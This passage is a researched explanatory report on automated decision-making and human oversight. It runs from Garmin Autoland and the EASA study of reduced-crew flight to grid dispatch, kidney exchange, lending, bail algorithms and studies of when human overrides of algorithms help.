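Garmin Autoland has had only one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Particle News reports that they also lost communication and that Autoland engaged as designed. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, landed the aircraft and shut down the engines.

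The automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had stayed conscious and had chosen to leave the system engaged. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the company also said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. This account of the pilots' condition comes from their employer, which has an interest in their reputation. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that nobody received medical treatment. The FAA opened an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

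The landing shows that the whole sequence can work in real airspace after a real equipment failure, but it is very weak evidence of how often the sequence would fail. If Autoland failed in half of all emergencies, it would still have had an even chance of succeeding in the first one. Garmin would need roughly 300 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 emergencies without a failure. Only one emergency has been recorded in more than six years, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

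The Colorado flight also wasn't the kind of emergency Autoland was mainly built for, in which the pilot is unconscious and the passengers can't fly. If the operator's account is right, the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so it is unclear whether the system saved anyone. Their decision to leave Autoland engaged may still have been sensible, because a shortage of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices. With Autoland engaged, a safe landing did not depend on the pilots' assessment of their own condition.

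The trigger is limited because software can detect that a pilot has stopped touching the controls more easily than it can determine why. The false announcement of incapacitation in Colorado did no apparent harm, but it meant controllers were handling an emergency that had been wrongly described to them.

### Ground avoidance and ALIAS

Engineers have also tried to bring automatic ground avoidance from fighter jets to private aircraft. AOPA reported in 2016 that the team behind Auto GCAS was developing a system to prevent mid-air collisions and crashes into the ground. The team tested it on a smartphone installed in a drone and loaded with a terrain database.

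The test suggested that a cheap device such as a phone could do the computing, but pulling an aircraft out of a dive also takes an autopilot with enough control over the aircraft and an accurate model of how it climbs. Many older light aircraft have neither. Pilots' attitudes may be easier to change. Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, said fighter pilots had resisted Auto GCAS for years but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

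DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a different approach with its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a programme to develop a removable kit that would let existing aircraft fly with fewer crew. In February 2022, the helicopter maker Sikorsky used its ALIAS technology to fly a Black Hawk with nobody aboard. Sikorsky has since promoted the technology for civilian work such as fighting wildfires. Removing the crew from a firefighting helicopter takes people out of danger, but a passenger flight would still have people aboard, so automation has to keep them at least as safe as a crew would.

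### The case for fewer pilots in airliners

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But a single pilot may fly some small jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24, if equipment such as the autopilot is working. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) explains that the difference is partly due to how many people an accident could kill. An airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as one of these jets.

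Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the crew. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one person to manage long stretches of cruise, and that new systems and training could make up for the missing pilot. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest, and the first proposal would let airlines use fewer of them. Supporters also say pilots would get more chances to sleep. The industry had aimed to start such flights in about 2025.

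The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the cruise proposal would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) considered how the situations a crew may face, from a routine radio call to a fire, would change with one pilot in the cockpit. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry and a large survey of pilots. Crews also flew two sets of experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking, and one in an A350 simulator to study equipment failures and other abnormal events.

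### What the second pilot contributes

One reason to have two pilots is that either may fall ill. The companion report on single-pilot flight cites US accident data for 1980–1989, which include 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. The other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and other on-demand flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. These figures strongly support having a backup, but they predate Autoland, which could now provide one in some small aircraft.

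Partial incapacitation is a harder problem for automation. The companion report puts the rate of sudden medical incapacitation at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. But in the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even if the pilots greatly overstated the problem, it is much more common for a pilot to be awake but unfit to fly than to collapse.

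In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras can measure drowsiness, but sunglasses or changing light may make them unreliable. Inactivity at the controls is also an unreliable sign, because a healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods in the cruise. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

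Being alone can also make a pilot tired. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The proposed single-pilot periods last 120 to 150 minutes. Current guidance already lets one pilot nap at the controls, but only for up to 45 minutes.

The sleeping pilot can't help immediately. Research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, though, crews handled an engine fire equally well with and without an interrupted rest. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. In the other experiment, many participants struggled to stick to a fixed recovery period, which they considered unrealistic in an emergency.

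A loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. In Colorado, by contrast, both pilots were awake when their cabin lost pressure.

The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaced cross-checking in general.

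Toilet breaks were another, more mundane difficulty. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go little more than two hours between breaks on average. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control to a colleague who might not be fully awake.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that reduced-crew flying is as safe as flying with two pilots. They didn't show that it would cause more accidents. Manufacturers had not given them details of several proposed systems, so they couldn't judge how well those systems would work. But the manufacturers are asking to remove an existing safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence.

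### The unions' objection and the reply

Organisations representing pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers oppose both proposals. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for ICAO's 2025 assembly, argues that automation should support a crew rather than replace part of it. It also points out that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, and would have less chance to do so if they spent much of each flight alone. A safety comparison of individual flights wouldn't show this loss.

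The unions say the proposals are about labour costs rather than safety. They have an economic interest too, since fewer pilots per flight could mean fewer jobs for their members. Neither side's interest settles the safety question, and the unions can cite an independent study. But their claim that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety goes beyond the study's findings. The financial case may also be weaker than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of such a change.

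The strongest reply to the unions is that the study covered only current cockpits. EASA says that a future "smart cockpit" could reduce workload, monitor the pilot's alertness and detect incapacitation, and so might make new arrangements possible. It wants the technology's benefit demonstrated first on flights with two pilots. Airlines could then collect data on how often the monitoring misses a drowsy pilot while a colleague is still there to notice.

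### The FAA ends some single-pilot flying

In September 2026, the US regulator, the FAA, withdrew exemptions that had allowed pilots with special training to fly certain Cessna Citations alone. These smaller jets normally require two pilots. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety concerns after a review found "widespread non-compliance" with the exemptions.

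The decision is therefore poor evidence about whether automation can replace a second pilot. It does show that permission to fly alone may depend on conditions that people fail to meet. Reduced crews in airliners could also fail to meet such conditions if, for example, a newly woken pilot ignored the required recovery period.

### Europe's rules for AI in aviation

EASA is also writing rules for AI across aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. The proposal sets general standards for technical assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

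EASA's guidance now goes further than these rules. In June 2026, the agency extended its concept paper on AI to cover advanced automation, which it calls Level 3, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The paper covers operations in which the human user is elsewhere or absent. It is a step towards approving such systems, but doesn't authorise airliners to fly with fewer pilots.

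The cockpit AI that EASA showcased in September was more modest. One finalist in its competition, FOR-DEC AI from the company Kairós, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what they are unsure about. Its name echoes FORDEC, the decision-making method that the simulator crew used to correct the wrong diversion airport. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions.

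## Which other civilian decisions do machines now make or advise on?

Outside aviation and medicine, software chooses which power stations run, approves or refuses many loans, and trades shares. It also scores job applicants, defendants awaiting trial and families reported to child protection agencies, usually for a person who makes the final decision. Some of the methods came from military research, as they did in aviation.

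### From air defence to airline seats and petrol

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a network of computers that watched North American airspace for enemy bombers. The US government asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to create it after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and IBM built the machines. According to IBM, the 1956 prototype showed commanders the air battle and could calculate the most effective use of missiles and aircraft against an attack. The full system linked 27 centres through 25,000 telephone lines.

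IBM used what it had learned from SAGE to build SABRE, a reservation system for American Airlines, whose agents had been recording bookings on handwritten cards. IBM's *Sabre* says that by the mid-1960s the system handled 7,500 reservations an hour and had cut the average time for each from 90 minutes to several seconds. IBM also calls it the first system of its kind, but Computer History Museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system* says other computerised reservation systems came before it. Like SAGE, SABRE shared current data over long distances, but it did not calculate what to do. It kept track of seats and passengers, while people set the fares. By 1986, airlines were using a SABRE product to make more profit from their fares. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* describes later software that set prices according to the seats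 left and the time of purchase.

The decision methods came mainly from operations research. In August 1940, the physicist Patrick Blackett assembled a group of scientists to improve the mechanical predictors that helped British gunners aim at bombers, according to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*. He formed another group the next year to study how to counter U-boats. These scientists advised officers, who still gave the orders.

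After the Second World War, the mathematician George Dantzig tried to mechanise planning for the US Air Force. He recalled in *Linear Programming* that planners had followed ground rules issued by their superiors because they could not compare all the possible plans. Even assigning 70 people to 70 jobs allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements. In 1947 he replaced the rules with an explicit objective, a single quantity to maximise or minimise, and invented the simplex method for finding the best plan without checking every one. The designers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, later made much the same change when they replaced the hand-written rules of its predecessor, TCAS, with a cost function.

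Dantzig's approach, linear programming, works when costs and limits rise in proportion to the amount of each activity. In 1951 a government computer needed 18 hours to solve an Air Force problem with 71 variables, according to INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007). Oil companies nevertheless began using it to blend petrol in about 1952, and Dantzig wrote that commercial uses soon eclipsed the military ones. Airlines later used related methods to assign aircraft and crews, and manufacturers used them to plan supply chains.

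### Software calculates and people set the terms

An electricity grid has to keep supply equal to demand from second to second. Someone therefore has to decide how much each power station should produce, a task called dispatch. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of that state's grid, leaves the routine calculation to software. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course, describes the process:

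1. The companies that represent power stations submit offers, which state the price of each additional amount of power. Some large consumers also state the price above which they would rather use less.
2. Those companies report every few seconds what each station is producing and the most and least it can produce.
3. Software checks which power lines could overload, including after an equipment failure, and how much each station contributes to the load on them.
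4. Every five minutes, a program finds the cheapest way to meet demand within those limits. It sends each station a target and calculates the price of electricity at each location.
5. Between these runs, another program adjusts output every four seconds to keep the grid's frequency at 60 hertz.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) for an hour. Plant A offers power at 20 per megawatt-hour but can produce only 80 MW. Plant B charges 50 and can supply the whole town if necessary. If *a* and *b* are the megawatts from each plant, the problem is:

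**Minimise 20a + 50b, subject to a + b = 100, a ≤ 80, and neither a nor b below zero.**

The solution is to take all 80 MW from A and the remaining 20 MW from B, at a cost of 80 × 20 + 20 × 50 = 2,600. If the line from A can carry only 60 MW, B has to supply 40 MW, and the cost rises to 60 × 20 + 40 × 50 = 3,200. The line limit costs consumers 600 an hour, or 30 for each of the 20 MW that B supplies instead of A. An engineer can compare this figure with the price of a stronger line.

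The calculation leaves out anything that nobody has priced. If A burns coal and a regulator charges it 40 per megawatt-hour for the pollution, A's power costs 60 and the town should buy everything from B. The software would switch to B at its next run, but it could not have calculated the value of cleaner air from the physics of the grid.

Texas also has to put a dollar value on the harm of a blackout. ERCOT's course gives this "value of lost load" as normally $5,000 per megawatt-hour. It plays a similar role to the cost of a miss in the threshold rule, and a higher figure justifies paying more for plants to stand by. Some plants could charge almost anything because only they can relieve an overloaded line. The program therefore runs twice in each cycle and caps these plants' offers in the second run. Regulators have to decide what cap is fair.

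The power stations have little discretion once they receive their targets. ERCOT may charge a station that misses its target by more than 5% or 5 MW, whichever is greater, but it waives the charge if the deviation helps correct a large frequency error.

The grid's operators have more freedom to depart from the program. In California, they can issue an "exceptional dispatch", an instruction that does not come from the market software. The California Independent System Operator's procedure *Real-Time Exceptional Dispatch* (2025) lists 20 permitted reasons, including preventing an emergency, testing equipment, keeping batteries charged for a difficult evening, and responding to conditions that the software is too slow to handle. If a problem isn't urgent and a plant can start within an hour, the dispatcher should first wait to see whether the software selects it. But operators may cut off customers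 to protect the grid without asking anyone more senior.

According to CAISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment*, the main reason for these instructions is to manage constraints that the software does not model. A wildfire near a power line, for example, can call for manual action. The operators are therefore exercising the second kind of judgement, deciding whether the model fits the case. They can do this because they have authority, information from outside the model, and a recognised procedure for using both.

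Kidney exchange uses related mathematics, but its terms are harder to agree on. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a suitable match. Two such pairs can swap if each donor matches the other pair's patient. In a three-way exchange, each donor gives to the next pair's patient. A pool of 200 pairs has more than 2.6 million conceivable three-way exchanges, although most would fail on medical grounds. Software searches for the best set of exchanges in which no donor appears twice.

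A committee has to choose what "best" means. Suppose pair 1 could swap with pair 2, and pair 3 with pair 4, allowing four transplants. Pairs 1 and 3 could instead join a three-way exchange with pair 5, whose patient is a child. This would allow three transplants and leave the patients in pairs 2 and 4 waiting. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the two swaps score 4 and the three-way exchange scores 3. If the committee gives the child a weight of *w*, the three-way exchange scores 2 + *w*, which is the higher score when *w* is greater than 2.

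The committee that shapes policy for the US national kidney-matching programme gives extra weight to some groups, including children and patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. Medical evidence can show how long such patients are likely to wait, but not how many other people should wait longer so that one of them gets a transplant. Doctors and patients may refuse a proposed match, and laboratories have to check that it is safe. The software therefore only makes recommendations, although the weights determine which patients receive them.

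### Software decides within limits

Software decides on consumer loans, trades shares and, on some roads, drives vehicles without waiting for a person to approve each decision. People set its limits and may step in when something unusual happens.

Many lenders estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, then apply a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the lender 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on average if the borrower doesn't. Under the threshold rule, the lender should approve applicants whose risk is below 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. If the lender's own borrowing costs rise and reduce its profit on a repaid loan to 500, the cut-off drops to about 9%. An applicant whose risk is still 12% would then be rejected, though she would have been approved before the change.

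Lenders often add fixed rules, such as a minimum age, and send borderline applications to an underwriter (an employee who assesses them individually). For example, the software might approve applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 10%, refuse those above 20%, and refer the rest. It might be that no employee reads the applications in the first two groups. The people who chose the cut-offs made the important judgements months earlier, about applicants in general.

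The MIT Sloan Management Review article suggests why this arrangement spread when earlier attempts at computer-aided management disappointed. The decision-support tools of the 1970s and 1980s usually needed skilled users, who then had to carry out the decision in a separate program. A modern lender can collect the application, score it and open the account in one system. Adding a person to every case would bring back much of the delay and cost the lender wanted to remove.

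Trading firms let software make decisions on much shorter timescales. Staff choose a strategy and limit how much the program may buy, sell or lose, and the program chooses the time, price and size of each order. The limits must apply automatically because a person can't review thousands of orders a second.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its limits on automated trading failed. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old, unused function, which a new type of order reactivated. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million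 trades in 154 stocks, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

The account where these trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop further orders. Staff were supposed to notice the problem on a monitoring screen. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the old function run on those servers too.

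Knight had people on the loop, and they made matters worse because they misunderstood the fault. An automatic stop at $2 million would have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The SEC fined the firm $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks before orders reach the market. The case is old, and trading firms have had good reason to improve their controls since, but it still shows that a written limit does little unless the system enforces it.

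### Software scores and a person signs

In hiring, dismissal, bail and child protection, organisations more often describe the software as advisory. Some welfare agencies use scores to choose which claims to investigate, and doctors receive scores alongside medical scans. A person is named as the final decision-maker, but the software may already have determined much of the outcome.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a program ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 25 applications, interviews five people and hires one. She has made a real decision about those 25, while the program has in effect rejected the other 475 without anyone deciding to. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose the successful candidate, but that doesn't help an applicant who was ranked 26th because the program misread her CV.

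A judge normally sees every defendant before deciding on bail. Many US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which relies on nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past failures to appear. It scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from one to six, and flags some defendants as more likely to be violent. Local officials decide which scores lead to which recommendations, such as release with supervision. Judges can ignore the recommendation, so whether the scores improve decisions depends partly on when judges do so.

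Child protection agencies must first decide whether to investigate at all. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that searches public records about a family after someone reports a concern and produces a score from 1 to 20. Staff consider the score alongside what the caller said. For the highest-risk cases, the county made investigation the default, which a supervisor can override. As with the step from level five to level six on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the default matters because the investigation goes ahead if a busy supervisor does nothing.

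Employers' use of software to manage existing staff is better documented. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports on a survey that asked more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries about 15 uses of software. Ninety percent of US managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

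These figures are high partly because the definition is very broad. According to a later OECD brief, it includes tools that collect data about workers without processing the data, and the tools need not use AI. A program that records working hours counts the same as one that recommends dismissals. Tools for more serious decisions are less common. Across the six countries, 14% of managers reported software for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. The list of tools did not include hiring.

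Sixty percent of the managers said the software improved their decisions, although the survey didn't test whether it had. Among those who used it, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% couldn't follow its logic. Managers who can't follow the reasoning behind a recommendation have little basis for rejecting it.

ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that a California law signed in 2026 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone. A person has to verify the decision, and the employer must tell the worker that it used such a system. Legislators dropped protections for gig workers and a broader duty to notify staff about AI that affects their work.

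In a lawsuit against Meta, current and former employees claim that the company used internal AI systems to score, rank and select people for a large round of layoffs, and that this disadvantaged staff on leave. If the claim is right, a manager who knew why someone's recorded activity had fallen, and could take the name off the list, would have added much more to the decision than one who merely approved the finished list.

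### What the adoption surveys count

The main official measure of AI use by American firms is a Census Bureau survey, with results published every two weeks. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure was 19.8% in the period ending on 3 May. It was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. TechInformed, citing a paper by another government agency, gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

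Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in "any business function". At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent doubling since then comes from the wider question. But adoption had already risen by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

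The answer also depends on who is surveyed. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, more than twice the share of firms that did. In Europe, surveys of algorithmic management differ even more widely. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) cites three and attributes the inconsistency partly to their wording and to whether they count workers or firms.

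| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, May 2026 | US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Population survey cited by Allen, November 2025 | US individuals who use generative AI for work | About 41% |
| OECD | US managers whose firms have at least one algorithmic management tool | 90% |
| Working conditions survey cited by EPRS, 2024 | EU workers affected by algorithmic management | 42.3% |
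| Enterprise survey cited by EPRS, 2024 | European firms that use algorithmic management | 14.5% |

None of these figures shows who makes the decisions. A firm whose owner asks a chatbot to polish an email and a bank that lets software refuse a million loan applications each count as one user of AI. A lender that uses an old statistical score might even report that it doesn't use AI, because its staff don't think of the formula that way. Weighting firms by their number of employees helps a little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that this raises the adoption rate in the Census Bureau's data from 18% to 32%. But employment is a poor guide to the number of decisions, since a firm that automates most of them may need few employees.

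Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that firms with AI used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%). The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing. Of the firms, 66% said they used AI only to augment workers' tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. EPRS likewise judges that most algorithmic management in Europe assists managers rather than replacing their decisions. This is reasonable evidence that fully automated decisions are a small part of what most firms do with AI. It is weaker evidence about the largest lenders or employers, which could make most of the decisions in their fields while being a tiny share of the firms surveyed. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted for the Census Bureau's supplement responded, which still gave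 about 117,000 responses.

"Augmenting" is also ambiguous. The recruiter who reads 25 of 500 applications could fairly say that software augments her work, but it has screened out 95% of the applicants. To find out whether people or software make the decisions, a survey would have to count decisions of a particular type and record how many took effect without anyone reading the case. For the rest, it would need to record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, whether the reviewer changed the result, and what would have happened if the reviewer had done nothing.

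Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications and refers 10,000 of them to underwriters, who depart from the software's suggestion in 3% of those cases. People have changed 300 outcomes, or 0.3% of the total, and the lender could truthfully say that people review difficult cases. The share could be this low because the software is very good or because the underwriters are too hurried to disagree. To find out which, someone would have to reassess a sample of applications without seeing the software's suggestions.

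Grid operators already collect part of this information. California's dispatchers log a reason code for every exceptional dispatch, and a separate monitoring department reports on manual dispatches and blocked instructions in CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Outsiders can therefore study how often and why people overrule the software that runs the grid. Lenders and employers could keep similar records, and regulators could require them to publish the totals without revealing anything about individual applicants.

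## Do people improve on an algorithm when they can overrule it?

People usually don't improve on an algorithm by overruling it if the decision is a yes or no and the algorithm already predicts better than they do. In most experiments, a person with an algorithm does better than a person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. The exceptions, which include a field experiment in child protection, give some idea of when an override is likely to help.

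### The break-even point

In a yes-or-no decision, an override reverses the algorithm's answer, so it either corrects a mistake or creates one. If a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm, overrides help overall only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrode.

Suppose an algorithm gets 850 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer overrides it 100 times, correcting 40 mistakes but changing 60 right answers to wrong ones. The number of right answers falls to 830.

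The algorithm is wrong in 15% of all cases but in 40% of the ones the reviewer overrode, so she is fairly good at finding its mistakes. If she had overridden 100 cases at random, she would have corrected about 15 and spoiled about 85, leaving 780 right. Her overrides still did more harm than good, because the algorithm was right in 60% of the cases she chose.

The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the algorithm is right 70% of the time, she breaks even when mistakes are 1.7 times as common among the cases she overrides as among all cases. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to be ten times as common. A reviewer who improved an old system's decisions can therefore make its replacement's decisions worse, even if she is as good at her job as before.

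If a false alarm and a miss have different costs, the break-even point moves, and the direction depends on whether the person overrides the algorithm to block a payment or to approve one. Let *e* be the share of overridden cases in which the algorithm was wrong. As in the threshold rule, F is the cost of a false alarm (blocking an honest payment) and M is the cost of a miss (approving a fraudulent one).

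- Blocking payments that the algorithm approved helps when e × M is greater than (1 − e) × F, which means **e > F / (F + M)**.
- Approving payments that the algorithm blocked helps when e × F is greater than (1 − e) × M, which means **e > M / (F + M)**.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even points are 10% and 90%. The same reviewer, right in 40 of her 100 overrides, then does a lot of good in one direction and a lot of harm in the other:

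| | Algorithm approved, reviewer blocks | Algorithm blocked, reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even share of algorithm mistakes | 10% | 90% |
| Saved by 40 correct overrides | 40 × 9 = 360 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Lost through 60 wrong overrides | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 9 = 540 |
| Net result | Gain of 300 | Loss of 500 |

The number of right answers falls by 20 in both columns, so counting right answers doesn't show whether the overrides were worthwhile. The table also shows why disagreements are hard to interpret. A person may overrule an algorithm because she predicts a different outcome, or because she accepts its prediction but weighs the errors differently. Researchers have to separate these reasons before they can say that someone overrides badly.

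### People against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%.

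These results are old, and the formulas were crude by current standards, which makes their success more striking. But the studies mostly compared a person working alone with a formula working alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes this comparison from the question of what happens when a judge receives the algorithm's advice. An algorithm may predict better than judges do without improving their decisions, because they ignore it or overrule it in the wrong cases.

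### The missing outcomes in bail decisions

Researchers have studied this question mainly in bail decisions, because the law often only requires judges to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence if released before trial. But courts never learn how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Jailed defendants may differ from released ones with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something important that wasn't in the record. If she jailed the defendants who were threatening witnesses, assuming that both groups would have behaved alike would make her look needlessly harsh.

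As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial way around this. The court in their data assigned cases at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants on average, so the people whom only the lenient judges released showed how some of the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

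In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just jailing the next most dangerous defendants.

The finding is specific to that model and that court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone. The algorithm recommended cash bail too often. A court that adopts a simple score can't assume it will get the gains of a research model.

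### When judges overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Unlike the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, who never saw the algorithm they were compared with, these judges received recommendations from an algorithm that scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. They overrode it in 18% of cases overall, 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

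Because the two kinds of error may not be equally bad, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose both release 80 of 100 defendants. Each time the judge jails someone the algorithm would release, she has to release someone it would jail. If the first person would have reoffended and the second wouldn't, the swap removes one miss and one false alarm. If it is the other way round, the swap adds one of each. If both would have behaved the same way, the number of errors doesn't change. Whether her overrides help or harm overall therefore doesn't depend on which kind of error is worse.

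Angelova and colleagues used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They plotted the judges' release rates against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different groups of risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done.

They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half.

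The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release among defendants who would have behaved the same way. Their advantage seems to have come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have, since they overrode it about as often as the other judges did and for defendants with similar records.

The results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by an estimate of its social cost, since judges who did worse than the algorithm may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The study can't rule out every other aim a judge might have had, but the law in that city didn't allow judges to pursue other aims at this stage. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted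 less than five minutes. Judges who questioned defendants at length might learn more useful information.

Evidence from other jobs is similar but more limited. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overrode a job test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not improve their decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the case. Radiologists have to work out how much the prediction adds to what they can already see in the scan, which is harder than choosing between the prediction and their own judgement.

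### Where combinations gain and lose

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

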